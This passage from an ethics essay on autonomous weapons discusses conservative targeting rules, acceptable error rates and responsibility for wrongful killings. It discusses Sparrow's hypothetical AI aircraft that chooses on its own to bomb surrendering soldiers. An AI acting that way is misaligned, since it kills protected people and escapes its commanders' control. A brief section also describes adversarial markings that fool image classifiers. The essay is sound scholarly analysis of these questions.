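An army can reduce this share by making the weapon more cautious, which lowers *f* relative to *d*, or by using it where there are fewer civilians, which lowers *C* relative to *M*. In this example, the choice of place reduces the share slightly more than the strict setting does, and it doesn't make the weapon miss more combatants. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* criticises people who treat reliability as a simple measure, and the example supports this criticism, since the same weapon on the same setting hits civilians in 17% of its engagements in one place and 1.1% in another.

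A longer search also gives the weapon more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it stays on its loose setting and checks each of the 1,000 people ten times, and that its mistakes are independent. The chance that it mistakes a given civilian for a combatant at least once is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. It would engage about 91 civilians and practically all of the 50 combatants, so nearly two thirds of its engagements would hit civilians. The true figure would be lower because real mistakes are not independent. If the weapon doesn't mistake a woman's umbrella for a rifle on one check, it probably won't a minute later either.

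### Surrender and wounds

Conservative rules can handle surrender even when its signals are ambiguous. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender, and that states disagree even about the white flag. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. A weapon designed to interpret each flag would often get it wrong, but a conservative weapon can hold fire in both cases.

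*Bombs, Bots* adds that recognised signals of surrender usually involve giving up the means to fight, which makes surrender easier to identify. The ICRC replies that a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. If there are no friendly troops to protect, the weapon can wait until the soldier has either put the rifle down or aimed it.

If the farmland munition's rule were to attack only armoured vehicles moving towards friendly lines, it would spare the stationary vehicle with its gun pointing to the rear without having to interpret the man's gesture with the pale cloth. It would also spare many parked tanks whose crews did not intend to surrender. But it would still attack a crew who decided to surrender while driving towards those lines.

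Wounded soldiers are a harder case because they may give no signal. The ICRC describes soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or crawl towards the enemy for help. *Bombs, Bots* suggests a conservative solution. If a weapon cannot recognise incapacity, its users can limit it to attacking only people who are clearly *not* incapacitated. Someone firing a machine gun is not hors de combat, even if he is badly wounded. A weapon that attacked only people who were firing would therefore spare nearly all of the helpless, though it would be of no use for an ambush.

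The ICRC still finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that sending a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or wounds might amount to an order to leave no survivors, which is a war crime. The ICRC's view seems right for weapons that attack anyone in enemy uniform, but less convincing for a weapon that attacks only people who are shooting at it.

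### Civilians who take up arms

A civilian's intent sometimes determines whether he has lost protection by joining in the fighting. The ICRC gives the example of civilians who steal weapons from a military base. Those who steal them to sell remain protected, while those who steal them to help the enemy do not, and a camera cannot tell the two apart.

*Bombs, Bots* describes a "conservative targeting program" that treats everyone as a civilian until there is conclusive evidence that they are taking part in the fighting. A weapon running this program would mostly spare lookouts, porters and people who call in mortar fire by phone, although some of them are lawful targets. It would attack people who aim weapons at friendly soldiers or civilians. According to the article, this is unlikely to endanger anyone the law protects.

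This may be too optimistic. In a country where the police have collapsed, a shopkeeper might fire at looters, and the looters might look like civilians under attack. The weapon would have to work out who started the fight, which takes more than object recognition. A stricter rule would let the weapon respond only to fire against itself or against soldiers whose positions it has in memory. This would protect the shopkeeper, but it would also prevent the weapon from stopping a gunman who was massacring villagers.

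### Civilians nearby

Proportionality seems to be the hardest part of the law to program, because it requires someone to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The ICRC notes that the advantage of destroying the same tank can change as a battle develops. A conservative rule avoids this weighing by forbidding an attack if the weapon detects any civilian near the target, since an attack that harms no civilians cannot cause excessive civilian harm.

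But such a rule can lead to more deaths among the civilians it is meant to protect. In the example of the enemy headquarters from *Bombs, Bots*, a rule against using autonomous weapons near civilians forbids the drone, which would kill fewer of them than the bomb. If the commander then calls off the attack, the rule has saved lives. If she instead drops the bomb, which is lawful in the example once the drone is unavailable, more civilians die than if the rule had allowed the drone.

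An army that adopts conservative rules for its autonomous weapons should consider what it will do when those rules forbid an attack. The rules work best if the army would then leave the target alone or send someone who can look more closely. If it would use artillery instead, less conservative rules might be better.

Holding fire can also lead directly to deaths. Suppose the farmland munition keeps circling because a tractor is parked near an enemy tank, and the tank goes on to shell a village. The farmer is protected, but the villagers are not. Holding fire therefore shouldn't be described as the option without victims, though this does not make the default wrong, since the munition would have no reliable way to tell which tanks will shell villages.

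### Enemies who learn the rules

Once soldiers learn that a weapon never attacks vehicles with a red cross, some will paint red crosses on their tanks. This is perfidy, a war crime in which fighters abuse the enemy's trust in a protected status. Galliott and Scholz reply that false markings are easy to see from the air, and that an army can check them against the Red Cross's records. Their weapon also aborts a strike only if the protected sign is unexpected, so people who have identified a false sign can tell the weapon to ignore it.

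They also discuss attempts to fool the image recognition itself. In one experiment, researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on stop signs, and a classifier labelled every one as a speed limit sign. Another team showed that a system which first had to find the sign in a scene still recognised it each time. Findings of both weakness and robustness tend to become outdated quickly, so an army would have to keep testing its own system.

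Other tricks need no technology. A tank crew who know that the munition attacks only vehicles moving forward can park whenever they hear it overhead. This only partly defeats the munition, because a parked tank with its gun pointing to the rear is not attacking anyone, and any enemy who imitates harmless behaviour has to be fairly harmless while doing so.

Hiding among civilians is worse, because it puts other people at risk. If the 50 combatants in the invented example move into a town of 10,000 civilians, even the strict setting produces about 5 civilian and 30 combatant engagements, so about 14% of engagements are of civilians. A conservative army would withdraw the weapon, which would give the enemy an incentive to keep civilians close by, as enemies already do when they face careful human soldiers. But soldiers can notice a new trick and adjust the same day, while the munition will remain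 vulnerable to it until somebody changes its rules.

### Whether the law of war is easier to codify

Even if nobody can reduce morality to rules, the law of war already consists partly of written rules. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, thinks this makes the law well suited to automation. He argues that the abstract part of the job is easier to program than the perceptual skills humans share with animals. A machine general might even be easier to build than a machine soldier, because people could tell the general how important a target is and how many civilians are nearby, while the soldier would have to perceive this itself. He also points out that people divide moral labour, so a machine, like a police officer, needs only enough morality for its own task.

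MacIntosh recognises that law may be more a continuing argument about what the rules mean than a set of clear rules, but he thinks a machine could cope with this. If a case has several defensible readings, the machine could pick one at random and assemble legal arguments for it. He thinks we might find the result acceptable, because law only has to be good enough. Random choice might be good enough for parking fines, but it seems much too casual when one defensible reading protects a man and another lets the weapon kill him. A conservative weapon would therefore attack only if *every* defensible reading allowed it.

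Schieman (2024), in *LAWS and the Law*, is more pessimistic. Some legal rules are almost as specific as a computer command, others are very general, and many depend on vague words. The First Additional Protocol requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air, and how strict this rule is depends on what "reasonable" means. Rules also have to be read together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously", and lawyers have generally taken this to prohibit assassination, which a machine could hardly infer from the wording.

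Schieman's examples show that it would be very hard to codify the whole law of war, but a conservative rule does not require this. It needs only conditions that are *sufficient* for an attack to be lawful, even if they exclude most lawful attacks. Vague words cause trouble mainly in borderline cases, so engineers can avoid much of that trouble by permitting only clearly lawful attacks. For example, a rule can allow a ship to shoot down a missile over open water without defining "reasonable".

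The anti-codifiability thesis still has some force against conservative rules. "An enemy armoured vehicle in empty farmland" looked like a sufficient condition for attack until the crew surrendered. Adding conditions makes such exceptions rarer, but if the thesis is true, no list of conditions will exclude them all. Holding fire also cannot fulfil legal duties that require action, such as the duty to search for the wounded.

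Schieman also doubts that a machine could be trusted if it learned only from examples of lawful attacks. At best, it would learn something resembling the ban on attacking civilians, perhaps with exceptions that nobody had noticed. Arkin's written prohibitions avoid this problem for the ban itself, but the problem remains if a trained classifier has to identify who is a civilian.

### Where the judgement goes

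Conservative rules therefore leave people with plenty of moral judgement to exercise before the weapon is launched. In the invented example, the strict setting spares about nine more civilians than the loose one but lets fifteen more combatants escape. If everyone the weapon engages dies, and those fifteen go on to kill more than 0.6 civilians each on average, the strict setting leads to more civilian deaths overall. Someone has to estimate how many civilians they would kill, and then decide whether deaths the army causes matter more than deaths it fails to prevent. Arkin's table of acceptable harm and the choice of area raise the same sort of question.

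This moves the moral judgement from the battlefield to an office, which is largely the point of the proposal, though one might object that it does nothing more. MacIntosh notes that programmers can take their time, have colleagues check for bias, and consult people with other perspectives. Some questions are better answered that way. For example, a team with test data can make a decent estimate of how often a system mistakes umbrellas for rifles, while a soldier in a dark street has no idea how often she does.

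The people in the office don't know the facts of the particular case. Conservative rules make up for this only to the extent that they exclude situations in which those facts would have changed the verdict. A commander could check this by imagining the strikes her weapon might make and asking whether she would have approved each one if she had been watching. She would approve nearly every strike by a gun that defends a ship at sea. She would approve a much larger share of the farmland munition's strikes if it attacked only advancing vehicles. She could not do this check for a weapon that hunts fighters in a crowded town, because she could not list the strikes it might make.

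## How much error is permissible

Even on its strict setting, the weapon in the invented example hits a civilian in about one engagement in sixty. An army could make the setting stricter, but the weapon would still make some mistakes unless it never fired. So anyone who would let armies use autonomous weapons has to decide what error rate to accept.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons by asking whether an army could justify the risk to each civilian who bears it. They do not rely on the view that the weapons are permissible if fewer people die overall when armies use them. Like many just war theorists, they accept that saving more people elsewhere does not by itself justify killing someone.

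### Bridges and malaria pills

The *tolerance level* of a system is the degree of reliability that morality or the law requires it to reach. To set it, people have to weigh the cost of building the system against its value, the harm it would do if it failed, and who would suffer that harm. A bridge, for example, might be required to stand for 100 years in temperatures from −20°C to 50°C, under vehicles of up to 5 tons.

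Suppose the bridge collapses and kills several people. If someone drove a 7-ton lorry onto it, the driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer and probably the inspector are to blame. But the cause might be a flood expected only once in 300 years. A bridge strong enough to survive it would have used money that could do more good elsewhere, so Simpson and Müller think nobody is to blame for these deaths.

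A single case may not show whether a drug is reliable enough. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine ought to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If Andy takes it and hallucinates, we can't tell whether the drug is worse than it should be until we know how many other people took it and what happened to them. The manufacturer may owe Andy compensation, since it knowingly sells a drug that can do this. But if the drug is as safe as it ought to be, the manufacturer has done nothing blameworthy.

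Autonomous weapons are like the drug in this respect. Suppose the tolerance level allows a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If a munition kills a farmer, his death does not show that the munition is too unreliable. If it is reliable enough, and the engineers, commanders and regulators have done their jobs, nobody is to blame for his death. Simpson and Müller deny that this is the responsibility gap Sparrow feared, because people who deploy an unfit weapon are still responsible for what it does.

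But the farmer had a right not to be attacked, and even a blameless mistake goes against that right. Simpson and Müller borrow a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. As they use the terms, an act *infringes* a right if it goes against the right but is permissible, and *violates* the right if it is impermissible. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers onto a track where it kills one infringes that worker's right but, most people think, does not violate it. If an army may use a weapon that sometimes makes mistakes, those mistakes can infringe civilians' rights without violating them.

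### Who bears the risk

There is a case for allowing no mistakes. People who cross a bridge choose to do so and benefit from it. Civilians in a war zone have not agreed to face autonomous weapons, and an army that uses them seems to protect its own soldiers by putting civilians at risk. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only toads have cars. The moles and badgers risk being run over and get no benefit from the cars, so somebody seems to be to blame whenever one of them is hit.

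To make this objection precise, Simpson and Müller use an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 to die. Lenman compares policies E and F, and they add G and H.

| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
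| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F leads to fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they were before any policy was adopted. Lenman thinks that people who impose risks must aim their precautions at the safety of each person affected. The policy's large benefits to everybody else do not justify it to someone among that million. If autonomous weapons are like policy F, they are unfair to civilians even if they save lives overall.

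Simpson and Müller think the weapons can be like policy G instead. The army's own soldiers are like the people who no longer face any risk, and civilians on the enemy's side are like the others, whose risk has halved. Policy H would be fairer, and Simpson and Müller think we should choose it if we could. But an army cannot transfer half of the safety a robot provides to enemy civilians. Rejecting G because it is unequal would leave everyone in more danger.

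They also compare the weapons to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new risk for the villagers, but they are better off if it makes them less likely to drown overall.

### Two conditions

Let *r*₁ be the risk that a civilian dies unjustly as a result of operations by an all-human force, and *r*₂ the same risk when the force includes autonomous weapons. According to Simpson and Müller, an army may use the weapons only if:

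1. *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁, and
2. *r*₂ is as low as is technically feasible.

They think some weapons will meet both conditions, most obviously those used in the air, under water, in space and on nearly uninhabited land. They expect the same of weapons that recognise tanks and artillery by their shape and heat. But even weapons that meet both conditions might be wrong for other reasons, for example because they make it too easy to go to war.

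The comparison with the dam is incomplete because the council that builds the dam does not cause the floods, whereas the army causes both the old risk and the new one. If a factory halves the poison it puts into a river, the people downstream are better off, but this does not justify the poison it still releases. So meeting the first condition helps only an army that could justifiably have sent human soldiers. An aggressor, for example, cannot defend its autonomous weapons by pointing out that its infantry would have been worse.

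Autonomous weapons could also lower the average risk to civilians while raising it for some of them. Suppose 100,000 civilians each face a 1 in 1,000 risk from human soldiers, so we should expect 100 deaths. Autonomous weapons reduce the risk to 1 in 3,000 for 90,000 of them. The other 10,000 are farmers, and the software often mistakes their tools for rifles, so their risk rises to 1 in 500. Expected deaths fall to 30 + 20 = 50, but the farmers are now twice as likely to die. This case is like policy F, so by Simpson and Müller's own reasoning, *r*₂ should be lower than *r*₁ for each group that testers can identify, not only on average.

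The second condition is too demanding if taken literally, because the safest autonomous weapon is one that never fires, and next year's software will probably be safer than this year's. Simpson and Müller explain the condition as a demand for reasonable precautions, so they presumably mean the lowest risk at which the weapon can still do its job. But then someone has to decide how much effectiveness to give up for safety, as they do when choosing between a loose setting and a strict one.

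### Soldiers with the same sensors

Whether a weapon meets the first condition depends on what equipment the human soldiers have. Suppose soldiers with binoculars wrongly attack civilians in 10 out of 1,000 attacks, and an autonomous weapon does so in 5. If a soldier looks through the weapon's camera and checks each target before it attacks, the figure falls to 2. The weapon on its own makes fewer mistakes than soldiers with binoculars, but it fails the second condition because the army could make civilians safer by having a soldier check each target.

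*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that we should compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use traditional ones, rather than compare machines directly with humans, because a weapon's reliability depends partly on its crew. For example, an anti-radiation missile usually homes in on the strongest radio source it can find, whether military or civilian. If it hits a civilian transmitter, it has behaved predictably, and the mistake was to fire it in that area.

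In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives several reasons to expect machines to do better than soldiers. Some, such as better sensors, would also help a soldier who could see what the machine sees. Another is that people under stress tend to ignore information that contradicts what they expect, and giving them better information does not always prevent this. The USS *Vincennes* had very good sensors, but Arkin mentions that this tendency may have contributed to its shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

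Sometimes a human check is impossible or nearly worthless. The enemy may be jamming the radio link, or the target may be too far away for a person to make out. Radio Svoboda quotes someone who says that the AI can see a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when a person may not see it at all. An operator who approves a square without seeing what is inside it adds very little. The drone could fly closer first, but this would give the enemy more time to shoot it down.

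### More attacks

Simpson and Müller's conditions are about the risk from a force's operations as a whole, not the risk from each attack. Let *n* be the number of attacks and *q* the average number of civilians that each attack wrongly kills. With the same civilian population, *r*₂ is lower than *r*₁ only if

*n*₂ × *q*₂ < *n*₁ × *q*₁

If autonomous weapons wrongly kill half as many civilians per attack, but the army attacks three times as often, the risk to civilians goes up by 50%.

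An army might well attack more often if its weapons are cheap and it has no soldiers to lose. Machines also don't hesitate. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War. Of the 400, 80% had had an opportunity to fire at enemy positions, but only 15% had fired. Historians have questioned these figures, but if the figures are roughly right, robots that fired at every opportunity would attack about five times as often as those soldiers did.

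A rare fault also becomes likely to occur at least once when there are enough machines. Karhu and Francis consider a company that sells 100,000 driverless cars, each with a 0.01% chance of getting into a certain kind of collision. The chance that none of them will is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0045%, and we should expect about ten such collisions. A general who orders 100,000 munitions should reason in the same way.

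But more attacks might end a war sooner, so one would have to count civilian deaths over the whole war, and in any wars that would not otherwise have happened. Erich Riesen, a philosopher who defends the development of autonomous weapons, responds on the Blog of the APA to the objection that safer wars are easier to start. He says the same is true of piloted drones and of anything else that protects soldiers, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be different. This is a good reply to someone who already approves of drones, but the effect would be bad even if many weapons shared it. In a country that would otherwise have been at peace, *r*₁ is zero, so no autonomous weapon could meet the first condition.

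### Soldiers' lives and civilians' lives

Suppose an army has to clear a village. If it sends infantry, it expects to lose ten soldiers and to kill two civilians by mistake. If it sends autonomous weapons, it expects to lose no soldiers and to kill four civilians. Counting total deaths favours the weapons, four to twelve, but the first condition forbids them because they double the risk to civilians.

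Simpson and Müller reject the view that an army may increase the risk to enemy civilians in order to protect its own soldiers. They point out that rejecting it makes their own task harder, since an army could use even less reliable weapons if the view were true. They are probably right to reject it, because soldiers are armed and trained, and many chose to take the risk, although conscripts did not.

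But the first condition may still be too easy to meet. Part of the risk that infantry pose to civilians comes from soldiers firing in self-defence, like the soldier at the night checkpoint. An army cannot excuse a robot's mistakes as self-defence, so the robot should do considerably better than soldiers. The second condition would presumably require this.

Riesen starts with the risks soldiers face. He extends Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, which was about the risk of death, to psychological risk and to *moral risk*, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrong. He argues that a state has strong reasons to use autonomous weapons even if they obey the laws of war only as well as the average piloted drone or similar system does. He adds that an army that sends machines can sometimes use non-lethal force where soldiers would have to kill to protect themselves. The engineer John Canning,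 for example, hopes to build a machine that targets people's weapons and not the people themselves.

If civilians face exactly the same risk with or without autonomous weapons, Riesen's argument favours using them, while Simpson and Müller's first condition rules them out. Riesen seems right about this case, since the soldiers gain and the civilians lose nothing. But estimates of error are never that precise, so an army should probably require autonomous weapons to have a lower estimated risk to civilians.

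The psychological harm of combat is well documented. Arkin cites a study from the Second World War in which 98% of surviving troops had some kind of psychiatric trauma after 60 days of continuous fighting. Riesen's argument about moral risk is weaker. He thinks it is better for many designers, testers and officials to share the blame for a wrongful death than for one young soldier to bear it all, because blame, like pain, gets disproportionately worse as it becomes concentrated. He concedes that a drone pilot who feels less responsible might kill more carelessly, but says that sharing the blame will have no effect on how an autonomous weapon behaves. It could affect the designers and testers, though, who may be less thorough if each expects only a tiny fraction of the blame.

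### Deciding in advance

When a munition dives on a farmer, nobody could justify the attack to him at that moment, so Simpson and Müller's argument works only if an earlier justification can be enough. Karhu and Francis defend a similar view. They reject the Reduction to Acts Thesis, which holds that we may program a machine to do something in a given situation only if an impartial human would be permitted to do it there.

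In one of their cases, three unconscious patients have a disease that will kill two of them and spare the third. A drug would save the two but kill the one who would have lived, and a doctor must give it to all three or to none. Once the doctor knows who would die, giving the drug means killing a healthy patient to save two others, which most people think is wrong. But if someone has to program a robot before anyone knows who would die, programming it to give the drug reduces each patient's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and this seems permissible.

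An autonomous weapon that meets the first condition for every group of civilians has a similar justification. Before the war, the army could have truthfully told the farmer that the weapon made him safer.

The philosopher Johann Frick would disagree. He thinks each stage of a procedure must be justifiable to everyone at the time it happens, even if a machine carries it out. Karhu and Francis reply that a machine is not a moral agent, so what it does later cannot be justified or unjustified. Only the human decisions to program and launch it need to be justified.

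That seems right, but it does not make every such program permissible. A machine that killed healthy people for their organs might improve everyone's chances of survival, but most people would still find it abhorrent. Karhu and Francis say only that a program has *some* justification if it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Simpson and Müller's case is easier to justify than the organ machine, because when a weapon hits a farmer by mistake, his death is not a means of saving anyone.

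Karhu and Francis also consider cases in which somebody could still stop the machine. They suggest, among other things, restricting their argument to cases in which nobody can. An operator who sees the munition diving on a farmer should call it off if she can, even though the program was in the farmer's interest an hour ago.

Their other kind of case is more worrying for war. Suppose a police force announces that its robots will kill everyone involved in any kidnapping, including the hostages. If this stops all kidnappings, it may be permissible to program the robots that way, although no officer could permissibly kill the hostages. An army might announce that its weapons ignore white flags, hoping that enemy soldiers will stay at home. But some would surely come anyway, and the law of war forbids an army even to threaten to take no prisoners.

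### The survey of American troops

To apply the first condition, one needs to know how much risk human soldiers pose to civilians. Arkin relies heavily on a survey of American troops in Iraq, the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). According to Harben (2007), in *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*, the team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between August and October 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, either by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property when it wasn't necessary. Arkin lists further findings, including these:

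| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent also agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels. This supports Arkin's view that machines would have an advantage because they do not get angry.

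But the survey does not give a figure for *r*₁. The Pentagon chose units that had seen the most combat, as the Associated Press reported at the time, so the results may not be typical even of American troops in Iraq. The 10% figure is for blows and damaged property, not wrongful killings, and it leaves out honest mistakes, which may kill many more civilians than cruelty does. An autonomous munition would also usually replace a pilot or a gunner, not a soldier who might hit someone while searching a house.

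Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam in which every man in heavy combat had seen atrocities or helped to murder non-combatants, compared with a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat. These figures are not error rates either, since twenty men can witness the same killing.

Evidence about the weapons that autonomous ones might replace would help in deciding how much error to permit. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, even GPS-guided missiles and laser-guided bombs, which humans control, have often hit the wrong places. To compare them with autonomous weapons, one would need to know how often this happens.

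### Errors in the field

The figures from Ukraine mostly measure whether drones hit what they aim at. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, and that software can now recognise targets from an average of about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from 2 km in ideal conditions. These figures don't measure how often the software picks the wrong target. A strike on a van full of civilians counts as a success if the software or the pilot mistook the van for a military one.

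The error rate is likely to vary a lot. According to The Gaze's *AI targeting systems boost accuracy of Ukrainian frontline drones*, developers warn that targeting software behaves differently depending on weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference. The model it describes recognises cars, trucks and motorcycles, which civilians also drive. Identifying targets would be much easier for the weapon in Simpson and Müller's example, which attacks only armoured vehicles and artillery. Recognition models also need constant updating as the enemy finds new ways to hide, according to CSIS.

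The clearest case of harm came on 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. An experimental AI system guided the drone entirely, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) describes these as the first civilian deaths that Ukraine has documented from a drone with such a targeting system. More such drones may follow, because the Nvidia minicomputer is available through resale markets, though it is not sold in Russia (Ruberry, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, 2026).

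This strike shows that autonomous weapons can kill civilians, but estimating an error rate would require knowing how many attacks such drones have made. The strike may not have been an error, since a drone sent to attack a city may be doing what its users want.

Information about the Ukrainian side is no better. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that drones in a test had full authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons. Even if the test took place, a count of successful kills would not show how many people the drones should have spared. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let its long-range drones choose their own targets, because they spend too much time over Russian cities and civilians.

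Simpson and Müller's first condition requires the rates of wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons and by humans in similar conditions, but no army appears to have published them. If piloted drones attacked the wrong people 1% of the time and autonomous ones 0.5% of the time, researchers would need data on about 4,700 attacks by each type of drone to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. They would also have to find out whom each attack hit, often behind enemy lines.

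## Responsibility for wrongful killings

Suppose armies did publish these figures, and they showed that autonomous weapons attack the wrong people much less often than soldiers do. Many critics would still object that nobody would be held responsible when one of the weapons killed someone wrongfully. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gives this as his main reason for not using autonomous weapons.

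Sparrow imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or misidentified anyone. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or that the bombing would frighten other enemy troops. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges. Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial when there is no pilot.

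### The argument from responsibility

His answer is that there is nobody we could justly try, and that this makes it wrong to use the weapon. In outline:

1. An army can fight justly only if there is someone we can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible, as long as they were not negligent, because they could neither predict nor control what the machine chose to do.
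3. We cannot justly hold the commander responsible, because her orders did not determine what the machine did.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because we cannot punish it.
5. So there is nobody we can justly hold responsible.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use machines of this kind in war.

Sparrow supports the first step by arguing that we owe it to our enemies to treat their lives as important enough that someone accepts responsibility for ending them. Otherwise we treat them "like vermin". Their families are also entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. If courts could not identify war criminals, they could not prosecute them, which would probably make wars much worse.

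He allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault, but objects to weapons that *typically* make it impossible to hold individuals responsible for the casualties the weapons cause. This qualification makes the argument harder to apply. If a commander sends the aircraft to destroy an armoured brigade and it does so, she is plainly responsible for those deaths, even if she did not choose which tank it hit first. Any responsibility gap must therefore concern killings that nobody ordered or expected. If these are rare, someone is usually responsible for the weapon's casualties.

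The argument is also about future machines. Sparrow thinks existing autonomous weapons are morally much like other long-range weapons, and he would presumably say the same of the farmland munition. But the argument also extends to some weapons that people fire themselves. A fighter pilot may rely on software that marks other aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong and she had no time to check it before firing, it is unclear how far we can blame her.

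### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004) had already named the problem in *The responsibility gap*, using mostly civilian examples. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally, a manufacturer passes control of a machine to its user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A user who burns her house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects candles to explode.

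Machines that keep learning in use do not fit this scheme. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The system has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable, and nobody can read its settings to find out what it has learned. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for what it did. Sparrow infers from such cases that we should stop using these machines, but Matthias considers that unrealistic. He thinks we will have to find some other way, in law and morality, to deal with the gap in responsibility.

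In a footnote, he dismisses the suggestion that the manufacturer could at least predict the lift's behaviour statistically, because statistics can't guarantee against errors. But people are often responsible for harms they could predict only statistically. A drunk driver does not know whom he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone. An engineer who knows that a weapon will attack some surrendering soldiers cannot excuse herself by saying she did not know which ones. Learning creates a responsibility gap only if nobody could have foreseen that *kind* of harm, or if the risk was small enough to be worth taking.

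Sparrow gives two reasons for not blaming the programmers. First, they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever uses it anyway is responsible. Second, the more autonomous the machine is, the less its choices depend on how they programmed it. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do once the children have left home.

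The first reason is a good one, but it only moves the responsibility to the army. The comparison with parents is weaker, because a manufacturer can test a weapon in thousands of staged surrenders before selling it and recall it if it behaves badly, which parents cannot do with a child. After the first unexplained massacre, the manufacturer can no longer claim that such killings are unforeseeable, so it shares the blame for the next one if it keeps selling the weapon unchanged.

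### Punishing the machine

Sparrow excuses the machine because he thinks holding someone responsible means treating them as a fit subject for punishment. On his view, we can punish a machine only if it suffers in a way that matters to us morally. If we later found out that it was innocent, we would have to feel that we had done it a serious wrong and owed it something. Without such suffering, it would not be punishment to dock the machine's wages (if it earned any), lock it up, give electric shocks to its damage sensors or destroy it.

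A machine that could suffer like this would have moral standing. We would have to care about its death in battle as we care about a soldier's, so replacing a soldier with it would have no moral benefit. Madock presents this as a paradox, since we could hold a machine responsible only once it had stopped being useful as a weapon.

*Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War* (Zárdai, 2023) argues that a machine with capacities very similar to ours could be responsible for its actions even if its program determined everything it did. Zárdai adapts an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Black is about to shoot Jones. Without Black's knowledge, scientists have put a chip in his brain that will make him shoot if he changes his mind. Black shoots Jones without changing his mind, so the chip does nothing. He could not have avoided shooting Jones, but he is still responsible for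 it. Zárdai nevertheless thinks it would be unacceptably cruel to create a machine with such capacities just to send it out to kill and be killed.

"Save nothing" may be too strong. If engineers could restore the machine from a copy made that morning, it might lose a day's memories rather than its life, although philosophers would disagree about whether the restored machine was the same one. Zárdai's objection would remain, because a human volunteer at least could have chosen a different life.

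The Gradient's essay on punishing robots argues that punishment need not hurt. It describes a robot with "machine guilt", an internal state that registers how seriously the robot has done wrong and changes how it judges similar cases in future. This robot would feel no pain, but it could respond to blame by acknowledging its fault and changing. The essay concludes that the robot would deserve blame within its own field of work. Destroying or disabling it could also serve some purposes of punishment, such as condemning what it did and teaching other robots not to do the same.

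People might hold machines responsible more readily than Sparrow expects. In one experiment that The Gradient describes, participants had to find seven objects to win a game. They all found more than seven, but a robot called Robovie insisted that they had found only five. Many argued with it, and 65% later held it accountable to some degree, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. But being annoyed with a robot over a game is very different from accepting its destruction as justice for a dead son. And if machine guilt is a mechanism for correcting errors, punishing the robot looks much like repairing it. The families of the surrendering soldiers might be glad the army had repaired it, but they would still want to know who had decided to trust it.

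### Commanders and child soldiers

The commander is the obvious person to hold responsible, and Sparrow says that armies prefer this answer. He agrees with it for weapons that are merely unpredictable, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. But he argues that a machine that really chooses its own targets is different. The officer's orders influence its choice without determining it, so punishing her for that choice would be punishing her for something she could not control.

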